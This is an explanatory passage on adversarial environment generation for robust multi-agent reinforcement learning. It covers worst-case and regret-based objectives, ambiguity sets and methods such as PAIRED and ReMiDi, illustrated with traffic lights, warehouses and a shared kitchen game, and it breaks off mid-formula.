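# Adversarial environment generation for robust multi-agent reinforcement learning

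## What it means to train a team of agents for the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's actions affect the others. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights, warehouse sorting, power grids and drone swarms. Training usually happens in a simulator, because a half-trained traffic controller would cause jams on a real road.

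A simulator needs conditions to simulate, which for traffic include how many cars there are, where they come from and which streets they use. A team that has trained only on typical conditions can do badly when the conditions change. Adversarial environment generation is a family of methods in which a procedure called the adversary searches for conditions under which the current team does badly, and the team then trains on those conditions. Simulating every possibility often takes too much computation, so the adversary has to estimate which conditions are worst, and the accuracy of that estimate limits how good the training can be.

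### Nine traffic lights as a Markov game

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) use a small example, a three-by-three grid of junctions with traffic lights and block lengths taken from central Athens. Each junction is an agent. Every second, it receives 79 numbers, of which 64 describe nearby traffic (speeds, queues, the distance to the closest vehicles) and 15 describe its own signal and those of its four neighbours. The agent then picks one of eight signal phases, each of which gives a green light to a set of movements that can safely happen together. Its reward rises with the mean speed on its incoming roads and falls with the length of the queues there.

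The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov game, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, define by six ingredients:

- a set of $N$ agents;
- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a reward function for each agent;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ from the present state $s$ and everybody's actions;
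- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

In the traffic grid, the state covers every vehicle and every signal. No single junction receives all of this information, so the game is strictly speaking partially observable.

A policy is the rule an agent follows: it gives the probability of each action for each observation the agent might receive. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ so that later rewards count for less:

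$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In a general Markov game, each agent has its own return and the agents may be rivals, but the traffic lights cooperate. Pei and colleagues add the nine local rewards into a single team reward and train all nine junctions on it. A junction rewarded only for keeping its own queue short could score well by pushing cars on to a neighbour with no room for them.

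The Q-function $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow their policies afterward. In principle, agents with an accurate Q-function can choose well by picking the joint action with the highest value. But nine traffic lights with eight phases each have $8^9$ joint actions, about 134 million, and every further junction multiplies that number by eight.

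The usual solution is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use anything the simulator knows, including the full state and the actions of all agents. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for cooperative teams, and as a design principle that many different algorithms follow. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that nobody has defined it formally. The traffic grid uses a modest form of centralisation, in which all nine junctions share one policy and each update draws on the experience of all nine. The division between training and execution also suits adversaries, because an adversary can have access to the whole network in the simulator and be removed before the lights are deployed.

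### Where the conditions enter

The transition rule above depends on an unstated assumption about traffic demand. In the first stage of Pei and colleagues' training, 400 vehicles an hour enter at each of the grid's 12 outer edges, and each vehicle heads for one of the other 11 edges with equal probability. If those rates change, the same signal settings produce different queues.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of dependence explicit by adding a free parameter $\theta$ to the transition rule, which becomes $P(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$. The parameter can represent wall positions in a maze, the friction of a floor or the demand on a road. Fixing it gives one fully specified environment, called a level.

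The designer often cares more about a type of day than about one exact setting. From here on, a group means one probability distribution over operating conditions, not a group of agents. The demand patterns in the traffic grid are groups because the simulator draws individual vehicles at random from each pattern's hourly rates, so no two runs are the same. Pei and colleagues used eight such patterns for robust training. One came from recordings of traffic in Athens, and they designed the other seven, including a north–south corridor and a rush towards the centre.

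### Average return and worst-case return

Write $J_k(\pi)$ for the expected return of the team's joint policy $\pi$ when group $k$ supplies the conditions. With $K$ groups, two summaries of performance suggest themselves:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\pi), \qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_k J_k(\pi)$$

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average, perhaps weighting each group by how often it occurs. Robust training looks for the policy with the highest $J_{\text{worst}}$, the worst-case group reward. The two can disagree, as these invented returns show (they are negative because they count waiting, so closer to zero is better):

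| Policy | Even demand | North–south rush | Inbound rush | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −30 | −100 | −50 | −100 |
| B | −50 | −60 | −70 | −60 | −70 |

Policy A performs better on average, but policy B performs better in the worst case. Policy B handles the inbound rush better, but in exchange its waits on quiet days are much longer.

Which controller is better depends on information that is not in the table. If the inbound rush takes up less than half the time and the other two groups split the rest evenly, policy A has the higher average. The worst-case objective does not weight groups by frequency, so a group that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs daily. An operator might still want B if a gridlocked centre blocks ambulances or if drivers value a predictable journey over a fast one. But choosing B is a judgement about how bad the different outcomes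 are, and an operator who includes absurd conditions in the list of groups will get a controller that is slow every day to guard against conditions that never occur.

A second difficulty is that some conditions are bad under every policy, so the team learns little from training on them. Some researchers therefore score conditions by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the team's own.

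### What an adversary can change

An adversary can attack a trained team in three places. It can change the environment, for instance by sending all the traffic in from the north. It can change the other agents, such as by giving a neighbouring junction a controller that the team has never encountered. Or it can tamper with what the agents observe and do, through a faulty queue sensor or a signal that fails to switch. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a test suite of over sixty tasks built around a similar division, with separate modules that disturb observations, actions and the environment.

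Robustness to one kind of disturbance doesn't seem to carry over to others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, power grids and traffic control, with 13 kinds of disturbance. Policies that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when noise affected a single agent's observations. So a team's ability to handle broken sensors is only weak evidence that it can handle unusual traffic.

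Adversarial environment generation varies the environment in which agents train. It also covers co-players, the other agents whose policies are not being trained, when the adversary chooses them together with the environment. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) uses laser tag to illustrate why an adversary would choose both together. An empty arena may be hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, while a maze may be hardest against one who hangs back. An adversary that picks the arena and the opponent separately can miss the hardest combination.

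### Finding the worst case while the team learns

The adversary could be a full reinforcement learner that plans a whole sequence of demand patterns to bring the grid to a standstill, but a contextual bandit is simpler. In each round it sees a context, picks one option and observes the reward of that option only. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that, unlike a reinforcement learner, a bandit takes the sequence of contexts as given and doesn't try to steer towards better ones. This makes it easier to train, because, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the task reduces to predicting the reward of each option in the present context and taking the option with the highest estimate. The learner never has to work out which of many earlier choices caused the present jam. In the traffic grid, the context is the average speed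 and density at each junction, the option is a blend of the eight demand patterns for the next ten minutes, and the reward is the total time vehicles spend waiting. A model trained this way to identify the worst group, or the worst mixture of groups, is a worst-case estimator. Its limitation here is that queues outlast the ten minutes, so a blend that looks mild now may cause a later jam that the reward doesn't count.

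Whatever form the adversary takes, it has to find the worst conditions for the current team, and these can change as the team is updated. In Pei and colleagues' results before robust training, the demand pattern recorded in Athens produced the longest queues, 105 vehicles on average, while one of the designed patterns, group 5, produced 65, among the shortest. Training on hard mixtures shortened the queues under every pattern, but the Athens queues fell to 33, the shortest of all, and group 5, at 51, became the worst. An adversary that still chose the Athens pattern would then have been training the team on its easiest traffic. Pei and colleagues trained their estimator against only the old controller and then froze it, which they list among the study's limitations.

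A single agent's weaknesses also change as it learns, but the problem is worse with several agents because each is part of the conditions the others face. When one junction learns to release cars in long bursts, the next junction downstream receives arrivals that aren't in any demand table. Similarly, Samvelyan and colleagues note that if an agent trains against copies of itself, records of which environments were hard become inaccurate as the copies improve. They instead keep frozen copies of past opponents, with a separate record of hard environments for each.

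### A short history

The idea of training against an opponent that represents everything that could go wrong comes from control engineering. One branch, H-infinity control, treats errors in an engineer's model as disturbances and designs the controller for the worst disturbance of a given size. Morimoto and Doya applied this to learning agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* around 2000, with an "actor" that controls the system and a "disturber" that learns to upset it. They tested it on a pendulum that the controller had to swing upright. After training with a 1 kg weight, the robust controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with thirty times the friction, while a standard controller could not. But the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, which is the same trade-off as between policies A and B.

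Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought the scheme to deep neural networks and simulated walking robots. They alternated between training the robot against a fixed adversary that pushed at its body and training the adversary against a fixed robot. They rejected a permanently fixed adversary because the robot could learn its behaviour, and they warned that an unreasonably strong one can make the task impossible. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. Domain randomisation avoids this problem by drawing environments at random instead of using an adversary, but its success depends on the ranges the designer picks. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues extended the worst-case idea to games with many agents by adding an imaginary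 player, "nature", who chooses the worst model of the game for each agent.

The idea of training for the worst group came from a different field, the study of image and text classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that did well on average but badly on particular kinds of example. One network labelled hair colour in photographs of celebrities with 94.8% accuracy overall but 41.1% on its worst group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. On its own, it left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, because the network already fitted its training photographs almost perfectly and no group had much error left to reduce. Doing well on a group's training data does not guarantee doing well on new data from that group. Worst-group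 accuracy rose to 86.7% only when they also kept the network from fitting the training data so closely.

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for automatically choosing environment parameters to suit the current policy. They found that random choice rarely produced interesting mazes and that an adversary rewarded for the agent's failure built unsolvable ones, so they trained their adversary to maximise regret instead. In 2023, Samvelyan and colleagues extended this approach to two-player games by choosing the environment and opponent jointly.

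The first of the bandit-based estimators came in 2025, when Liu, Iloglu and colleagues applied the group method to a parcel-sorting warehouse in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*. The method usually works by gradually shifting weight towards the groups with the largest errors. This assumes fairly stable data, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the policy does. Simulating every group at each decision was far too slow, so they trained a contextual bandit to predict the worst group. Pei and colleagues applied the bandit to traffic lights later that year. Their follow-up, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), addresses the frozen estimator by continuing to train the bandit alongside the traffic-light controllers, on a grid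 of 25 junctions and a 30-junction map of Monaco.

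## Choosing the conditions the team must withstand

An adversary can search only among the conditions that its designer allows. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions that the trained policy should withstand. If it is too small, the policy has no protection against conditions outside it, but including absurd conditions hurts everyday performance.

Designers commonly define the set of conditions in one of three ways. They can list a finite number of groups of conditions, usually from records of past operation. This keeps the conditions realistic and the search short, but the list contains only what somebody has recorded or thought of. They can write a parameterised generator, such as a program that turns a string of numbers into a maze. The generator can produce environments nobody has seen before, though some may be impossible. Or they can start from a nominal model, the best available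 estimate of how the environment behaves, and include every model within some distance of it. This approach needs no scenarios and has the most developed theory, but the distance rarely corresponds to anything an operator could measure.

### Building groups from records

Liu and colleagues built the groups for their parcel-sorting warehouse from four years of arrival records. They clustered the days by week number into 21 groups, assuming that days close together in the calendar follow the same distribution. For each group, they estimated a multinomial distribution over pairs of destination and time of day. Each pair's probability comes from the share of the group's packages that went to that destination at that time. They simulate a day by drawing one pair for each package.

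Estimating one distribution per cluster averages away some of the variation between real days. Suppose a cluster holds two days of 10,000 packages each, and one destination received 2,800 packages on the first day and 3,200 on the second. The estimated share is 30%, and about 95% of simulated days will send that destination between 2,900 and 3,100 packages. Both real days fall outside that range. Finer clusters would separate such days, but each distribution would then be estimated from less data.

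Conditions missing from the records are a bigger problem. If a destination's share lies between 10% and 30% in every group, no mixture of the groups gives it an expected share of 50%, so the team will never train on a week when a strike at a rival carrier sends half of all packages to that destination. Liu and colleagues also hold the total daily volume constant, so their set includes unusual patterns of packages but no surges in volume.

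They assume that any future pattern will be a combination of recorded ones. The team still sorted well when they tested it on some distributions outside the set, which is encouraging but is evidence only about those distributions. Designers can also add invented groups to the recorded ones, as Pei and colleagues did for traffic.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Write $P_1, \dots, P_m$ for the distributions of the $m$ groups. Liu and colleagues take as their ambiguity set every mixture of them:

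$$\mathcal{M} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

There are infinitely many mixtures, but the adversary has to check only the $m$ groups, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. To prove this, fix the team's policy and let $J_g$ be its expected reward under group $g$. The expected reward under a mixture is the weighted average of the $J_g$. If $J_{\min}$ is the smallest of them, then

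$$\sum_{g} q_g J_g \;\ge\; \sum_{g} q_g J_{\min} \;=\; J_{\min}.$$

Putting all the weight on the worst group gives exactly $J_{\min}$, so no mixture is worse than that group.

In the earlier traffic table, policy A had returns of −20, −30 and −100 under the three groups. Weighting the groups 50%, 30% and 20% gives an average return of −39, and weighting them 10%, 10% and 80% gives −85. The average falls to −100 only when the inbound rush has all the weight.

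The result assumes that the adversary mixes distributions, not physical quantities. In an equal mixture of a northern rush and an eastern rush, each day brings one or the other with equal probability, not half of each at once. Suppose a junction makes drivers wait 20 hours in total under either rush, because it can leave one light green most of the time. If half of each rush arrives together, the lights have to keep changing, every change wastes a few seconds, and the total wait might be 35 hours. The average wait under the mixture of distributions is still 20 hours, but the blended traffic is worse than either rush alone. The traffic adversary of Pei and colleagues blends flows, so it can't just check eight patterns one at a time.

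The same distinction applies to the warehouse. If a future week's destination shares are halfway between those of two recorded weeks, each day is a blend of the two recorded patterns, even though the week as a whole looks like a mixture. This does no harm if the penalty is the number of packages above each destination's capacity. For a given allocation of capacity, a blended day then overflows no more than the average of the two recorded patterns, and so no more than the worse of them. With other penalties, a blend could be worse than both.

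The proof also requires the rewards to average in the way described. They do for a single step (the case Liu and colleagues prove) or for a whole episode under one randomly drawn group, but they may not if the group changes during the episode. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a two-state system that earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One transition rule always sends it to the first state, and the other always sends it to the second. Starting in the first state with a discount factor of 0.9, the system earns 10 under the first rule and 9 under the second. If a coin toss picks the rule at every step, the system stays where it is half the time and earns 5 on average.

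### Generating environments that have a solution

Generators can produce unsolvable environments, such as the mazes that Dennis and colleagues found, so a designer may want to check that each environment is solvable before the team trains on it.

Checking whether one agent can solve a maze takes little compute. A search program marks the starting square, then every open square next to it, then their open neighbours, and so on. If it runs out of new squares to mark before reaching the goal, the maze has no solution.

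A team may be unable to solve an environment even when each agent has a route to its goal. For example, two robots that must swap ends of a corridor one square wide each have a clear path when alone, but together they are stuck unless there is somewhere to pass. An exact check of whether the environment is solvable has to search over the positions of all the robots at once, and five robots on 100 open squares have about nine billion joint positions.

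A test that takes less computation is to run a planning program or an earlier policy in the environment. One success proves that a solution exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out, so a designer who discards every environment that fails the test will lose the hardest solvable ones along with the impossible ones. The generator can also avoid creating unsolvable environments by drawing a set of compatible routes first and placing walls only where no route passes.

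Some traffic demand is more than any signal controller can handle. If a lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles per hour of green light, and two crossing lanes each receive 1,000 vehicles an hour, each lane needs a green light 56% of the time. That adds up to more than 100%, so the queues will grow under any controller. Some of these cases may still be worth keeping, since real roads become overloaded and some controllers handle overload better than others.

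### Neighbourhoods around a nominal model

A small error in the model can completely change how a group of agents behaves. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* with a game between a fisherman and the police, in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. They solved the game for two cities that differ only in one model parameter, which is 0.049 in the first city and 0.051 in the second. The fisherman lost his licence in the first city's solution and was never punished in the second's. A robust version of the game had the same solution in both cities.

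The robust version is a robust Markov game. It keeps the agents, states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov game but replaces the single transition rule with a set of rules. For every state $s$ and joint action $a$, agent $i$ considers all distributions over the next state that lie within a radius $\sigma_i$ of the nominal distribution $P^0$:

$$\mathcal{U}_i(s,a) = \Big\{ P \;:\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} \big| P(s') - P^0(s' \mid s,a) \big| \le \sigma_i \Big\}$$

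This distance, the total variation, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The agent's worst-case value at step $h$ then follows from its values at the next step:

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(s)} \Big[ r_{i,h}(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_i(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{i,h+1}(s') \Big]$$

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Suppose the nominal model gives a 70% chance of a clear road worth 10, a 20% chance of a queue worth 5 and a 10% chance of a jam worth 0. The expected value is 8. In the worst distribution within a radius of 0.1, ten percentage points shift from the clear road to the jam, and the value falls to 7. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a different neighbourhood, which mixes the nominal distribution, with weight $1-R$, and any distribution,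 with weight $R$. With $R = 0.1$, the worst case puts the weight $R$ on the jam, and the value is $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.2$.

Both neighbourhoods let the adversary move probability to any state, however implausible. In the Athens traffic grid, where a step lasts one second, a radius of 0.1 would allow a 10% chance that an empty network is gridlocked a second later. Shi and colleagues mention other distances, including the Wasserstein distance, which increases more when probability moves to states that are further away. To use it, the designer has to define how far apart any two traffic states are.

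Shi and colleagues' definition also gives each agent its own adversary, so a game with $n$ agents becomes a game with $2n$ players. This makes sense for rivals, because what hurts one may help another, but it suits a team less well. Suppose two traffic junctions earn −8 and −2 in a northern rush, and −2 and −8 in an eastern one. Their separate worst cases add up to −16, but only one rush can happen at a time, so the team never earns less than −10. A single worst case for the whole team fits better, and *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) lists it as a problem for future research.

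### How often the adversary may switch

A list of groups doesn't determine whether one group lasts for the whole episode. Suppose the reward at each step depends only on the group active at that step, and the team earns −1 then −5 under group A, and −5 then −1 under group B.

| Adversary's choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| B throughout | −5 | −1 | −6 |
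| B, then A | −5 | −5 | −10 |

The team loses 6 against an adversary that must keep to one group and 10 against one that may switch at each step. If the groups are bursts of arrivals, A may well follow B within a day, and the team should prepare for −10. If they are seasons, that switch won't happen within a day, and −10 is needlessly pessimistic. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, argue that many applications call for an adversary that cannot switch. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov game with one agent.) Their examples include aircraft of different shapes, since an aircraft's shape doesn't change from one second to the next.

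Liu and colleagues nonetheless use the switching version. Their training target uses the worst group for each state and joint action separately, so a group that describes certain weeks of the year can be replaced by another between two decisions. The resulting policy is protected against sequences of arrivals that the records give no reason to expect, but it may perform worse on ordinary days.

Switching also prevents the team from working out which condition it is in. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the adversary decides which is which. If the adversary must keep its first choice, an agent with a memory knows the right option after one try. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can earn about 4.3, while the best agent without a memory earns 2.4. If the adversary can swap the options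 each time, memory doesn't help, and the best policy is to toss a coin, which earns 2.4. If the adversary can also see the agent's choice before it decides, the agent earns nothing.

Theorists call the switching adversary's ambiguity set "rectangular", meaning that the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in all other states. In the example with groups A and B, if the choice at step 1 is plotted on one axis of a graph and the choice at step 2 on the other, "A throughout" and "B throughout" are opposite corners of a rectangle. A rectangular set must also contain the other two corners, "A, then B" and "B, then A". Grand-Clément proves that, against a policy without memory, an adversary that sees the current state and can switch at every step does exactly as much damage as a fixed adversary choosing from the set with the missing corners added.

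The neighbourhoods of Shi and colleagues give the adversary more freedom, because it chooses separately for each joint action as well as each state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this amounts to letting the adversary see the action before responding.

Researchers accept this pessimism mainly because it makes the problem solvable. In a rectangular set, the worst case in each state is a separate small problem, so the backward calculation works. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) gives tractability as its reason for assuming rectangularity. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every case. A short list of groups avoids this difficulty because one can simulate each group in turn.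 But finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even when the list contains only two fixed transition rules.

Zouitine and colleagues avoid this problem by building up a list of environments during training. Their algorithm solves one fixed environment, searches for the environment in which the resulting policy does worst, solves that one, and adds it to the list. The next policy picks the action whose lowest value across the solved environments is highest. The method was competitive with leading robust algorithms on standard benchmarks, but it can stop too early if the search for the worst environment isn't accurate enough.

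## Choosing the score that makes an environment count as bad

An ambiguity set limits which environments the adversary may search, but the adversary also needs a score to rank them. Ranking by the team's return alone can favour environments where every policy performs poorly.

Researchers mainly use four scores. In their definitions, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy in that environment, $\pi'$ is a partner's policy, and $p_\theta$ is the current policy's success rate in $\theta$.

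| Score | Environment the adversary picks |
|---|---|
| Lowest reward | $\arg\min_\theta U_\theta(\pi)$ |
| Highest regret | $\arg\max_\theta \,[U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)]$ |
| Lowest return with a given partner | $\arg\min_\theta U_\theta(\pi, \pi')$ |
| Highest learnability | $\arg\max_\theta \, p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$ |

Suppose a success earns 10 and a failure earns 0, and the adversary can choose from three environments:

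| Environment | Best possible return | Current return | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 2 | 20% | 8 | 0.16 |
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.09 |

Scoring by lowest reward selects the unsolvable environment, while scoring by either regret or learnability selects the hard one. If the team earned these returns with one particular partner, using the partner score also selects the unsolvable environment.

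Training in an environment where every action returns 0 is a waste, because reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the returns of different actions. The adversary also gains nothing by changing the environment, since no other environment can score lower. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary pushed at its joints. They gradually raised a cap on the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary had its full strength, the version trained to minimize the robot's reward drove its return to zero for the rest of training.

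Regret and learnability can rank environments differently. An environment that the team solves half the time has a regret of 5 and a learnability of 0.25, so it ranks above the hard environment by learnability but not by regret. A solvable environment that the team has never solved has the highest possible regret, 10, but a learnability of 0.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the learnability formula as an expected improvement, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from and $1-p$ is its room to improve. With several agents, the paper sums $p_i(1-p_i)$ over them, which can miss failures of teamwork. If one robot always reaches its goal and blocks another by doing so, their success rates are 1 and 0, so the learnability is 0 even if both could get through by taking turns.

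### What minimax regret guarantees

A policy that makes its highest regret over all allowed environments as small as possible is a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \,\big[U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

If a team's highest regret across the allowed environments is 3, its return is never more than 3 below the best possible return in any of them. Lowest-reward training similarly guarantees a minimum return, but one unsolvable environment can make that guarantee useless. If the lowest possible return is 0 and every policy gets 0 in the unsolvable environment, then every policy has the same worst case and the objective scores them all equally.

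Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds in every solvable environment, every minimax-regret policy does too. The proof requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure to be larger than the spread of rewards within either class. Suppose successes earn between 9 and 10, depending on speed, and failures earn between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible then has a regret of at most 1 in any environment, while one that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least 8 there.

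Regret-based training produces such a policy if it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither the team nor the adversary can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it may not converge.

### Estimating regret with a second agent

Computing regret requires the best possible return, which researchers rarely know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates it with a second learner. The adversary builds an environment, and both the agent in training (the protagonist) and the second learner (the antagonist) attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

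$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_{\tau^A} U_\theta(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U_\theta(\tau^P)\big]$$

Here $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are the attempts of the antagonist and the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. An unsolvable maze scores 0 because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the difficulty rises as the protagonist improves. On two difficult test layouts, a labyrinth and a maze, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a lowest-reward adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomisation never succeeded on either.

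The estimate can be too low when neither agent can yet solve a solvable environment. If success earns 10 and failure earns 0, the estimate is 0 although the true regret is 10. The estimate can also be too high. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics experiment with PAIRED in which the adversary could change the resistance of a joint during an episode. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their returns grew, but it no longer measured regret, because the agents were not attempting the same task. An adversary that has to fix the whole environment before either agent moves can't inflate the gap in this way.

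### When learning stalls

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that, even with exact regret, learning can stall when the adversary keeps choosing environments where the agent's regret cannot be reduced further.

The paper's main example uses two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Its best strategy across both is to toss a coin, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in each. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9. It therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and a policy that tosses a coin there but fails every ordinary maze still counts as a minimax-regret policy.

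Teams can have the same problem when the best policy for an environment relies on information the agents don't have. An agent controlling a traffic junction will lose some time, however long it trains, if it can't observe whether the next burst of cars will come from the north or the east.

Beukman and colleagues' refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games:

1. It finds a minimax-regret policy in the usual way.
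2. It freezes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the environments the adversary has selected.
3. It removes those environments from the adversary's options and solves the game again on the rest, changing only behaviour that is not yet frozen.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the adversary has selected every environment.

Each round leaves regret unchanged in the environments already selected and cannot raise the highest regret among the others. In the example, the agent keeps turning left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes while it learns to solve the ordinary mazes.

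The practical version, ReMiDi, runs a small number of rounds, such as four. In one test, the adversary could give simulated robots either a walking task or a guessing task with large rewards and penalties. Regret-based training concentrated on the guessing task, and the four-legged "Ant" robot scored −50 at walking, compared with 257 with ReMiDi. With training that selected for the lowest reward, it scored −49.

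Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to contain regret that no training could remove, and they note that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires knowing which sequences of observations each environment can produce. Switching to learnability wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent that chooses randomly between the two arms of a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability, 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues' training method reduces this risk by mixing randomly generated environments with the selected ones.

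### Return against regret in a shared kitchen

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) argues that regret is the wrong score for cooperation. The study used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and receive a joint reward of 20 for each dish they serve. The researchers generated 6,000 layouts on a seven-by-five grid and used a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach the pots, ingredients and serving points.

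As in MAESTRO, the agent trains with frozen earlier copies of itself, each with its own list of hard layouts. Here the list holds up to 1,000 layouts in which the agent earned least with that partner. The adversary tends to pick the partner whose list contains the lowest return, and then favours low-return layouts from that list. You and colleagues compared this method with three others:

- MAESTRO itself, which scores layouts and partners by estimated regret;
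- Robust PLR, which stores randomly generated layouts with high estimated regret and trains only on those;
- domain randomisation.

They tested the agents on five unseen layouts, ranging from kitchens where the cooks could work in separate areas to kitchens where they had to coordinate closely to avoid collisions. One test partner was a human proxy, a program fitted to data from human players. With this partner, the return-based method earned the highest average reward on all five layouts. Using return instead of regret as the score also improved both their own method and Robust PLR on all five.

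They then recruited 20 people as partners. The return-based method came first on four layouts but not on the hardest one. Participants ranked it as the most collaborative partner and their overall favorite, although they ranked the four methods similarly on the hardest layout.

The results with the proxy are averages over 100 runs but only three random seeds, so each method has three separately trained agents. The runs measure how well those agents play, but give little evidence of how well a fourth would play. The same agents played on all five layouts, so the layouts are not independent confirmations. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a 5% chance that all three agents from the first outscored all three from the second.

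You and colleagues explain the result by saying that regret measures the cost of a suboptimal decision "without considering coordination". This doesn't follow from the definition. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines regret in a game with several agents as

$$V^\theta(\pi^*, \pi_{-i}) - V^\theta(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $V^\theta$ is the expected return in environment $\theta$, $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of its co-players, which are the same in both terms. In a cooperative game, both terms therefore include what the agent earns together with its partner. If the best possible agent would serve ten soups with this partner and the current one serves two, poor coordination shows up as a regret of eight soups. If the partner blocks the only corridor and no agent could serve anything, the regret is zero, but a lowest-return adversary would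 still choose that pair. And if the best possible return is the same for every pair of layout and partner, regret is a constant minus the return, so the two scores rank the pairs identically.

The approximation is a more likely explanation. The regret-based methods in the study used a stand-in called positive value loss:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\Big)$$

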